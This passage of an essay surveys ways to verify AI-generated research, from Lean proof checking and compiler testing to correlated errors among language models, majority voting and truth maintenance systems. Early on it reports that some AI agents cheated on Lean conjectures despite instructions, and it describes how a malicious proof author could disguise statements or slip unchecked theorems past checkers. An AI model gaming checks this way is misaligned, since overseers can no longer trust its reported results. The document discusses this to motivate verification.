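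Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics. The problem is harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often ordinary translations fail. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about the relevant passages, it found each of the two mismatches in just over three minutes, although confirming them by hand took much longer.

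### Checking proofs from an untrusted author

Lean's manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain accidental mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the reader or exploit a bug. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. Some evidence supports this caution. The Next Web reports that when DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 conjectures stated in Lean, 14% cheated despite instructions not to.

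A malicious author could change the notation to make a weak statement look like a strong one, or add an unchecked theorem to Lean's internal records. Rute (2025) pointed out in a discussion among Lean users that the command for listing axioms may not be enough protection, because it is part of the user interface and could have bugs.

The manual's strictest procedure uses a tool called comparator. Someone first writes the intended statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, confirms that it proves the same statement, and checks it again with Lean's kernel, an independently written checker, or both. An invalid proof could then pass only because of a bug common to every checker used, a flaw in Lean's logic, or a fault in comparator or its isolated environment. The trusted file could still contain the wrong statement, so an agent shouldn't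 write both the statement and the proof unless someone else reviews the statement and its definitions.

Software engineers have tested how much protection a verified core gives in practice. CompCert is a compiler that translates C code into processor instructions. Its developers used the proof assistant Coq to prove that its main translation stages preserve what the code does. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They ran each program through several compilers and compared the results, since a disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong.

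Over three years, testing with the tool Csmith uncovered more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. The errors that made the CompCert compiler silently produce wrong code were in a part that its developers had not verified. After about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no such errors in CompCert's verified middle stages, though it had found some in the middle stages of every other compiler tested.

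CompCert also produced some instructions containing a number too large for the space available. The formal description of the processor had left out the size limit, so the proof held for the description but not for the real processor. The next program in the process rejected these instructions before they could do any harm. Testing was therefore still useful after the proof, because it could expose faults in the unverified parts and in the description the proof relied on. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, also had to revise their specification many times to match the behaviour they wanted.

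### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI released ten AI-generated results in mathematics and computer science. Its staff helped formalise the proofs in Lean, and the company accepted responsibility for their correctness (OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). On 6 October, it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model but formalised only some of them. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could have problems.

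OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, so those two inherited the error. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof or clarify which results depended on which. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that the company found the problems in an internal audit, but some other accounts credit outside experts.

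The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the error rate may be different, because some of the revisions were minor and nobody has checked all the other manuscripts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation by late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, considered seven relevant and found only one that was formally verified.

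Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. These failures don't affect a theorem that Lean has verified, because it is true however many attempts came before it. They matter for unformalised proofs because the share of accepted results that are wrong rises with the share of attempts that are wrong, as with the hard steps in the earlier chain example. Readers can't estimate what share of the manuscripts is wrong without knowing how OpenAI selected them.

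Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. An automated research program could follow the same rule by labelling every result as verified or unverified and letting later proofs build only on verified ones. It could still explore unverified results as conjectures. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the agents took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Formalisation may take longer in other fields if Lean's library lacks the definitions they need, so a program may still have to choose which results to formalise.

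OpenAI has been more cautious with a later result. In October, it said its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory used in particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists is withholding the 1,147-page proof until its members are convinced it is correct. This stops other researchers from building on a proof that might be faulty, but far fewer people can look for mistakes.

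### What proof can do for empirical research

Lean can prove that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it can't test whether claims about the world are true. In the earlier example about an honest model, result R1 was that the labels in a dataset were correct. No proof can establish that, because someone has to look at the answers and judge whether they are deceptive. An agent could add R1 to Lean as an axiom, but Lean would not check whether the labels were correct. It would list R1 as a dependency of every theorem that used it, so if R1 turned out to be false, the list would show which theorems had lost their support.

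The reasoning between observations is often easier to verify. Suppose the probe in that example agrees with the labels on 96% of 2,000 new test answers. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem in statistics, limits how far a random sample is likely to stray from the true average. Here it gives a lower bound of

0.96 − √(ln 20 / (2 × 2,000)) ≈ 0.933

with 95% confidence. Lean can check the theorem and the calculation. The bound holds if the test answers are independent random draws from the population of interest and if the agent fixed the probe before seeing them. It concerns only agreement with the labels, which may themselves be wrong.

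Developers can also prove properties of code, such as that no answer appears in both the training and test sets, or that a database query never returns deleted records. The second proof would have prevented the inflated totals in one of the earlier agent failures. A proof might have caught the reversed sign in Chang's protein structures, but only if the specification had the right sign. If the same person had written the code and the specification using the same wrong convention, the proof would have succeeded despite the error.

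Researchers can formalise derivations in the physical sciences too. *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026) does this, with help from ChatGPT and Claude, for a standard way of building solutions to the equations of two-dimensional flow. The result is about the equations, and experiments are needed to test how well they describe a real fluid.

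The final claim in the honesty example, that the model is honest, is harder still because it has no agreed formal definition and tests support it only to some degree. A program could prove that the claim's combined probability follows from the stated probabilities and dependencies. This would catch an agent that multiplied the probabilities of correlated results as if they were independent, provided the dependencies were written down. If a prediction then failed, agents would have fewer places to look for the mistake, which would probably be in the data, the definitions or one of the listed assumptions.

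## Does deriving a result several times catch the errors?

A proof assistant can't test a claim about the world, so an automated research program needs other ways to check such claims. The most obvious is to have several agents derive the result separately and accept the answer that most of them reach. This works well unless the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

Engineers first used the idea for hardware. In 1952 lectures, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable components by running several copies of each and taking a majority vote. If each copy fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, at least two of three copies fail with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

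Copies of a hardware component can fail independently because they wear out at different times. Software doesn't wear out. Its faults are all design mistakes, which are present in every copy, so a vote can't correct them. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* therefore cautions that the success of redundant hardware doesn't carry over directly to software.

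In the 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming to get around this problem. N separate teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority output. With two versions there is no majority to settle a disagreement, but the disagreement still gives a warning. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing's slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Chen and Avizienis hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes, so that two versions would seldom fail on the same input.

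### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small missile-defence program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests and compared each version's 241 outputs on each test with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

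Six of the versions never failed, and the average version failed on only 0.07% of tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if the versions failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the two angles, 0° and 180°, at which three points lie on a straight line. Every shared fault involved versions from both universities, so having the same teacher can't explain these mistakes.

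Voting in groups of three versions still cut the average failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004%, a factor of about 18. If the versions had failed independently at the measured rates, voting would have cut it by a factor of more than 600. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the three-version system's failure rate by a factor of roughly 35.

Avizienis and three of his former students objected that the experiment had tested careless programming, not N-version programming. They called it a small class exercise with too little testing and no proper rules for isolating the programmers. Their own study at UCLA had produced six versions. The programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance testing, and only one pair of these faults was identical.

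In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their versions had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA specification was longer because it prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for different designs. Counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code, often caused Knight and Leveson's programs to fail on the same input. A NASA-led experiment with 20 versions, developed by a process close to UCLA's, had also given results inconsistent with independence.

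Another objection matters more for research than it did for missile defence. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the failed versions produce the same wrong output. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has still failed. But a research program can wait for an answer, and when two agents reach different wrong answers, their disagreement exposes a problem. Yes-or-no questions don't have this advantage, because two wrong answers always match.

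The critics may have been right that a stricter process would produce fewer shared failures, but they hadn't measured it. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for the program they had tested. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that testing can't justify the assumption of independence for systems that must almost never fail, such as flight controls.

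### Why separate teams fail together

In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published an explanation of why separately written programs fail on the same inputs, even if the programmers share nothing except the problem. Some inputs are harder than others, and everyone is more likely to fail on the hard ones.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. If two teams work separately, the chance that both versions fail on that input is θ(x) × θ(x). The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. Since the variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average,

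P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If the versions failed independently, only the first term would remain. The variance can't be negative, so two versions fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and more often unless every input is equally hard.

Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of failing on 90% of problems and a 50% chance on the other 10%. The average failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%. If failures were independent, two agents would both fail 0.059² of the time, or 0.35%. The actual figure is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or about 2.5%, which is seven times as high. When one agent fails, the problem is probably a hard one, so the other agent also fails 43% of the time.

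A majority vote helps little in this example. A vote among three agents is wrong 5.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for one agent and 1.0% for three agents whose errors are independent. Almost all the remaining errors are on the hard problems, where the vote is wrong half the time. If agents failed on 60% of attempts at those problems, adding more agents would make the vote less accurate on them, because a large group would nearly always choose the wrong answer. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a related result for language models, that correlated errors can keep a majority vote's error rate above zero however many models are added.

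The program could instead accept an answer only when two agents agree. For yes-or-no questions, this lowers the error rate among accepted answers from 5.9% to 2.7%. That is still far above the roughly 0.1% required for a 50-step chain to be reliable 95% of the time. Requiring more agents to agree lowers the rate further, but can't catch a mistake that every agent makes.

### Forcing different methods

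Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that have to use different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty for each input, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance can be negative if the problems that are hard for one method are easy for the other. The two methods then fail together less often than independent methods would. In the earlier example, suppose that method A has its 50% failure rate on one tenth of the problems and method B on a different tenth. Each method still fails 5.9% of the time, but both fail on only 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 of the problems, or 0.11%, which is about a third of the rate for independent failures.

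Chang's EmrE structures, for example, conflicted with the structure from electron microscopy, which didn't depend on his faulty program. In the invented example about an honest model, a second agent could avoid repeating the labelling mistake by using answers the model gave after being told to lie. Nobody would then have to judge from the wording whether an answer is deceptive.

Superficial differences between derivations may not be enough to prevent shared errors. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with 23 AI models, five kinds of agent software and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry tests. On 429 of a million tests, at least two of these 48 failed together, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

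Most of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. The specification requires each program to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so the program needs to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is too large if the triangle has an obtuse angle. The mistake appeared in all three languages. In 87 of the 158 pairs of imperfect programs written with different agent software, both programs failed exactly the same tests.

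Coincident failures exceeded the number expected under independence by a smaller factor than in 1986, but this doesn't mean that AI agents fail more independently than students. One very unreliable program accounts for about three quarters of the 115 expected coincidences, because a program that fails often will overlap with others by chance. Within each language, there were 17 to 155 times as many coincident failures as expected.

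Groups of three programs failed an average of 131 tests, compared with 387 for single programs. One unreliable program caused more than half of the single-program failures, so part of the gain came from outvoting it. When two programs in a group both made the geometry mistake, their wrong answer won the vote. The results cover one specification, with one program for each combination of model, software and language. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) found that the gains from combining AI-written programs depend on the specification, the language and how the programs were generated.

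Telling copies of one model to reason differently may not help either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried this on competition mathematics, with instructions such as to begin with small cases or to work backwards, and found no benefit. It also gives a formula for how many independent votes N correlated ones are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would count as only 3.3. A similar limit applied to the ten reassuring papers in the safety assessment.

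### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. In a set of 71 models, pairs matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

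Models from the same company agreed on more wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Shared errors make checking less reliable, as well as voting. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, wrong answers were marked correct whenever the grader had given the same ones. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the grader. Using a different model as the reviewer therefore reduces the problem of a model reviewing its own work but doesn't eliminate it.

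Random guessing is a weak baseline, since people also choose tempting wrong answers. Some answers marked wrong may also be right. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined seven test questions on which at least 36 of 37 models had chosen the same option marked wrong, and six of the questions turned out to be faulty. As models improve, faulty questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors. This could explain part of the higher agreement between accurate models, although Bradley considers such questions exceptional.

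*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The results closely match Eckhardt and Lee's model. On any one question, the random variation in separate attempts was almost uncorrelated, but if one model's average answer was too high, another's usually was too. The correlation between models was 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Averaging many attempts would therefore remove the random variation but leave the shared error. Answer-key errors were not the main cause of the overlap in errors, which changed very little when the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers were removed.

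In October 2026, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues tested 15 current models on 305 four-option questions about Colombian law (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*). A majority vote of the models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure would be inflated if it includes questions that only one model missed, where agreement is automatic.

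The 15 models averaged 74.6% accuracy. Majority voting removed more than a third of the average model's errors and beat 11 of the models, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that it does not help is too strong. The vote lost to the best model because the weaker models' votes counted equally. Using the best model alone would be more accurate, and a modest set of test questions would probably identify it, since the models ranked similarly across areas of law.

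They also note that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this as a sign that the group as a whole "knows" the answer. But if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, so the figure is weak evidence of what the models know. A program also can't use a right answer among the 15 without some way to recognise it.

Open-ended problems avoid this difficulty because lucky guesses are rare. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 leading models on open-ended mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 5.2%. A statistical model of their correlations had predicted 2.3%. A vote among the 67 can answer at most 94.8% of the problems correctly, because it can only choose an answer that some model has given. Combining models rarely beat using the best one alone, and any gains came from models that failed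 on different questions.

Results for code are similar. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. Voting achieved less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and no combination beat the best model. Combining programs from different models worked better than combining several from one model.

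### Voting through a million steps

The best result for repeated derivation comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), in which a system called MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. MAKER made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

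A new agent handled each move. Its prompt contained the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and it had to return the next move and the new position. The system kept asking for answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is wrong with probability e, the errors are independent, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

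1 / (1 + (e/(1 − e))^k)

At an error rate of 0.1% and a required lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves. The whole million-move solution would then be correct 99.9% of the time, while a single agent working without votes would make about a thousand mistakes on average. Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong result about a thousand times rarer, so long chains can reach the very low error rates they need with a number of votes per step that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

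This depends on the errors being nearly independent. If the model had given the same wrong answer 60% of the time at even one of the million moves, that answer would have had a 77% chance of winning the vote and ruining the solution.

Several features of the task and the system made this unlikely. The moves were small and similar in difficulty. Error rates stayed about the same as Meyerson and colleagues added disks, so the variance term in Eckhardt and Lee's formula was probably small. The prompt gave a strategy that allowed exactly one correct move at each step, so the agents had nothing to interpret. Each agent started with a fresh context, so earlier reasoning and rejected answers could not influence it.

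MAKER also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Long answers were rare, so these rules hardly changed the overall error rate, but they reduced shared errors. When the system accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected by chance.

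Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors beforehand by running the same 10,000 random moves twice, and no move went wrong in both runs. At an error rate of about one in a thousand, each run would contain around ten errors, so this check could have missed a moderate overlap. One move in the full solution needed 18 rounds of voting, which suggests that a few moves were much harder than the rest.

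Agents could vote in the same way on some research work, such as copying numbers from tables, converting units or applying a fixed labelling rule to clear cases. But the votes confirm only that the agents followed the instructions. If the strategy in the prompt had been wrong, agents voting unanimously at every step would still have followed it. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately supplied the strategy to test whether the agents could carry out a plan, and they leave open how a system could find the right way to divide up a new task. Because a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, the experiment is evidence about the agents' reliability rather than their ability to make discoveries.

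### When agreement comes from overlapping groups

Human science provides evidence on whether repetition catches errors when each derivation is a whole study. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2018), in *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results*, collected 51,292 published claims that a drug increases or decreases the activity of a specific human gene. They compared each claim with a large set of automated experiments and counted it as replicated if the effect went in the same direction.

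Claims with the most support in the literature replicated 45% more often than chance, compared with 19% for claims with little support, most of which appeared in only one paper. But if a few central scientists dominated the work on a claim, it was no more likely to replicate than a claim from one paper, however many papers supported it. Among widely supported claims, those from separate teams were 55% more likely to replicate than those from small clusters of people who often worked together.

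Papers that shared an author agreed on the direction of an effect 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers with no common author. Someone who judged claims by the agreement between papers would therefore trust the overlapping groups more, although those groups' claims replicated less often.

Danchev and colleagues did not control who studied what, so other differences between the claims could explain part of these patterns. The automated experiments were also an imperfect standard, since a drug can affect a gene differently in different cells. Claims replicated more often when the papers used different methods or cited different earlier work, but these two factors and the separation between teams added little once the analysis included the level of support and the dominance of central scientists. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from having different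 people and how much from using different methods.

In an automated program, the overlap between agents would consist of shared weights, prompts, datasets and notes. The program can log most of these, so it could check what two agents had in common before counting their agreement as confirmation. It could also measure the overlap directly by giving both agents problems with known answers and counting how often both get the same problem wrong.

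## How can a system withdraw everything that rested on a false result?

When a check exposes a false result, the program has to find every later result that relied on it. The cumulative knowledge process doesn't include this step, so false results on other branches stay in use. A truth maintenance system performs it automatically by recording the reasons for each belief and withdrawing beliefs whose reasons fail.

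Jon Doyle published a well-known design for a truth maintenance system in 1979. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) summarises it. A separate program, the problem solver, makes the inferences and reports each one to the truth maintenance system, which tracks only which beliefs follow from which, without using their meaning. Doyle later used the term "reason maintenance", which is a better name because the system cannot determine whether a belief is true.

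### Beliefs that are IN or OUT

In Doyle's system, a belief is IN if the program currently has a valid reason for it and OUT if it doesn't, even if the belief is true. A reason, or justification, has two lists, one of beliefs that must be IN and one of beliefs that must be OUT. The second list lets the program hold a belief by default, for example that a dataset's labels are correct unless somebody finds a fault. A belief needs only one valid justification to be IN.

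For the invented example about an honest model, the justifications might look like this:

| Result | Must be IN | Must be OUT |
|---|---|---|
| R1: the labels are correct | – | "The labels are faulty" |
| R2: the probe is accurate | R1 | – |
| R3: the probe works on new topics | R2 | – |
| R4: training against the probe reduces deception | R3 | – |
| R5: the model passes a behavioural test | – | "The test is faulty" |
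| R6: the model is honest (first justification) | R4 | – |
| R6: the model is honest (second justification) | R5 | – |

All six results start IN. Suppose people relabel some of the answers and find that the original labels track hedging instead of deception. An agent enters "The labels are faulty" as a belief. R1's justification now fails, so R1 goes OUT. R2 then loses its only justification and goes OUT, and the same happens to R3 and R4. R6 loses its first justification but stays IN because R5 still supports it.

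R6 keeps its status even though it has lost some of its evidence. Using the earlier figures for independent risks, losing R4 raises the chance that R6's support is misleading from 1% to 10%. A program that acts on probabilities therefore has to recalculate them as well as update the labels.

Suppose the logs show that the behavioural test's pass mark came from R1's dataset, so R5 depends on R1. An agent has to cancel R5's original justification, because adding a second one that lists R1 would leave the original valid and R5 IN. Cancelling the original is easiest if it was written to hold only while "The test uses R1's dataset" is OUT. Once it is cancelled, R5 goes OUT, and so does R6.

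Circular reasoning can make a result seem supported after its original basis is withdrawn. Suppose an agent has also recorded R4 as a reason for R2, reasoning that training against an inaccurate probe would not have worked. When R1 goes OUT, R2 still seems to have support from R4. But R4 relies on R3, which relies on R2. A reviewer who read the reports one at a time could easily miss this loop. Doyle's system rules out such loops by requiring a belief's support to trace back to a starting point without passing through the belief itself.

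The records also save work when a withdrawal turns out to be a mistake. If the original labels were right, the system marks R1 to R4 as IN again without repeating any experiments. Correcting faulty labels, however, creates a new dataset that the old probe was not trained on, so an agent has to rerun the work behind R2, R3 and R4.

### Choosing which belief to give up

Sometimes a program can detect that its beliefs conflict but not which one is false. Suppose users catch the model lying, which contradicts R6. Doyle's system uses dependency-directed backtracking, which traces R6's support back to the default assumptions behind it and withdraws one of them. If R6's current support runs through R4, the search leads to R1. Withdrawing R1 doesn't end the conflict, because R6 is still IN through R5, so the system has to search again and withdraw R5 too.

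When the system withdraws a default assumption to put R1 OUT, it records a reason to believe "The labels are faulty", even though nobody has looked at the labels. An agent that later reads this entry could mistake it for a finding.

A simpler method, chronological backtracking, undoes the most recent choice whether or not that choice caused the problem. De Kleer compares the methods on a small puzzle with three unknowns, each with two possible values. Every value requires a lengthy calculation. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 calculations, and chronological backtracking takes 14. A program that records what each result depends on needs only six, because it never repeats a calculation. It also stores each contradictory set of assumptions so it can avoid that set in future. If each calculation were a training run, avoiding the repeats would save a lot of computing time.

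Tracing the dependencies produces a list of results that could be false but doesn't identify which one is. Belief revision theory studies how to choose which beliefs to give up. Its best-known version, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, follows a principle of minimal change, which means accepting the new information and giving up as little as possible of what you believed before. Later work ranks beliefs by how entrenched they are and, roughly speaking, gives up the least entrenched first.

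Minimal change can lead a program to reject the wrong step in a chain of research results. The program could withdraw R1, along with R2, R3 and R4, which depend on it. Or it could keep all four and reject only the inference from R4 to R6, by deciding that less deception in training doesn't show that a model is honest. It has to withdraw R5 in either case. The second repair withdraws less, but if the labels are faulty, it leaves four unsupported results in use. Only new evidence, such as a fresh set of labels, can show which repair is right.

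### Keeping several sets of assumptions

Doyle's system can hold only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer found this limiting in programs that diagnosed faulty electronic circuits, because they had to compare several possible faults. His assumption-based system gives each belief a label that lists the sets of assumptions under which it holds.

Let A be the assumption that the dataset's labels are correct, B that the behavioural test is sound, and C that the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. R1 to R4 hold under {A}, and R5 holds under {B}. Going from either R4 or R5 to "the model is honest" also requires C, so R6 has the label

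{A, C} or {B, C}

The system builds a label by merging one set from each premise, then drops any set that contains another. If an agent derived R6 from R4 and R5 together, the system would drop the resulting set {A, B, C}, because {A, C} is already enough to support R6.

C appears in both of R6's sets, so the two supports are not independent. If the ten reassuring papers in the safety assessment had the same kind of label, and somebody had recorded their shared theory as an assumption, a simple search would find it in every label.

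When the fresh labels show that A is false, the system records {A} as contradictory and deletes every set that contains A. R1 to R4 then have empty labels, which corresponds to OUT, and R6 keeps {B, C}. If R5 turns out to need R1's dataset, its set becomes {A, B}. Because that set contains A, R5 and R6 also end up with empty labels. As in Doyle's system, this works only if an agent also cancels R5's original justification. De Kleer advises against deleting justifications directly, because that can force the system to revise every label. He recommends attaching an extra assumption to any justification that might need to be withdrawn, then marking that assumption as contradictory to withdraw it.

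The main advantage is that rival explanations can coexist. Let H be the assumption that the dataset's labels follow hedging. A and H can't both be true, so the system records {A, H} as contradictory, but agents can still work out what follows from each separately. The probe should seldom flag truthful answers that hedge if A is true, but should flag most of them if H is true. An agent could compare these predictions to choose its next experiment. De Kleer's circuit programs used the same idea. They assumed that each component worked, and the best next measurement was the one that revealed most about the unverified assumptions.

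The drawback is the number of possible sets, which is 2^n for n assumptions. Five assumptions give 32 sets, and 1,000 give a number with 302 digits. De Kleer argues that his system is still practical with 1,000 assumptions because it stores only the smallest sets and most contradictions involve just a few assumptions. He thinks it is hard even to construct a problem that forces the system to consider every set.

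But labels can become unmanageable long before that point. Suppose a result needs 20 premises, and each premise has two independent supports, each resting on its own assumption. The result's label then contains 2^20 sets, or just over a million, from only 40 assumptions. Deriving each premise repeatedly by different methods would create this structure. A large program could avoid storing such labels by tracing a result's support only when somebody asks for it.

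### Dependencies that nobody recorded

Neither system detects that a premise is false. In the example, people had to relabel the answers first. The systems also cannot follow a dependency that is missing from their records, and even careful authors leave out many dependencies.

Mathematics should be the easiest field in which to trace dependencies, because a proof is supposed to cite what it uses. Bérczi, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Connected Theorems*, used a language model to extract 1.88 million theorems from about 102,000 papers and link each theorem to those cited in its proof. They warn that many links are missing. Authors sometimes use a theorem without citing it in the proof, mention the source only in the introduction, or cite a whole paper without saying which result they need. Bérczi and colleagues don't estimate how often this happens. Their method also drops citations to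 work they couldn't match to a preprint in their collection, so not every missing link is an author's omission.

The same graph contains theorems that restate one another, and merging them is difficult at this scale. Duplicates are a serious problem for retraction. If one agent records that "the probe is accurate" and another that "the probe reliably detects deception", withdrawing the first leaves the second in use. De Kleer stresses that two versions of the same belief must share one entry.

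Recorded links between results can also be wrong. *Micropublications* (Clark, Ciccarese and Goble, 2013) cites a study in which most of the citations sampled appeared to be copied from other papers' reference lists. A system that treated every citation as a dependency would withdraw results that did not depend on the false one.

Even a log of every file an agent reads gives only an approximate list of what a conclusion relies on. *MemShift* (2026), a study of how agents maintain personal memories, found this when it tested what happens after a person revokes consent to use some of their data. An agent may ignore a file it has read, or rely on an assumption from its training that appears in no file.

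### Rebuilding and tracing results

Software engineers solve a similar problem with build systems, which record the source files that each part of a program needs. When a programmer changes one file, the build system reruns only the steps that depend on it. Some related systems update a result only when somebody asks for it. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) describes one, Adapton, which marks affected results as "dirty" until then. The paper also recommends that an agent's memory keep a list of checks that failed after earlier changes, so that a later revision returns to unfinished repairs.

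A build system could handle much of the honesty example. After somebody corrected the labels, it could retrain the probe, retest it and repeat the training run from R4. But as *MemShift* points out, knowing what to redo helps build systems because their rebuilds are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs give the same output. An agent that redoes an analysis may choose a different method or word its conclusion differently. If R4's conclusion changed, the program couldn't determine whether the corrected labels or the agent's new choices were responsible. Saving the scripts and random seeds helps with the calculations, but written interpretations still need to be reviewed again.

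Data provenance is the record of where data came from and how it was produced. With PROV, a standard vocabulary for provenance, a system can record, for example, that one dataset derives from another and which process created it. But these records usually describe files, and a single file can contain many claims that rest on different evidence.

Some researchers have therefore proposed records for individual claims. A nanopublication states one claim in a formal language, together with its source. Clark and colleagues object that this leaves out the evidence. Their alternative, a micropublication, can be just a sentence with its author's name, but it can also link the sentence to data, methods, other claims and objections.

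One example is a paper claiming that the drug rapamycin reverses signs of Alzheimer's disease in genetically engineered mice. The claim relies on the paper's own data, on methods such as a maze test of memory, and on earlier work showing that rapamycin blocks a biochemical pathway and that these mice are a reasonable model of the disease. If the mice turned out to be a poor model, a claim-level record, unlike a list of references, would show that the measurements were still valid but revealed less about Alzheimer's.

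Such records take effort to write. Clark and colleagues note that earlier attempts to have authors write structured summaries faltered because the authors gained little from it. AI agents could write these records for every result, but a program would then depend on the agents to identify their own premises correctly.

### Agents that withdraw old conclusions

Most memory systems for language-model agents don't track which facts depend on which others. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) reports that one popular system, Mem0, overwrites or deletes an old fact when a new one conflicts with it. Another, Zep, marks the old fact as no longer valid, but only one fact at a time. If a project's deadline changes, Zep doesn't recheck the meetings and assignments that people had planned around the old date.

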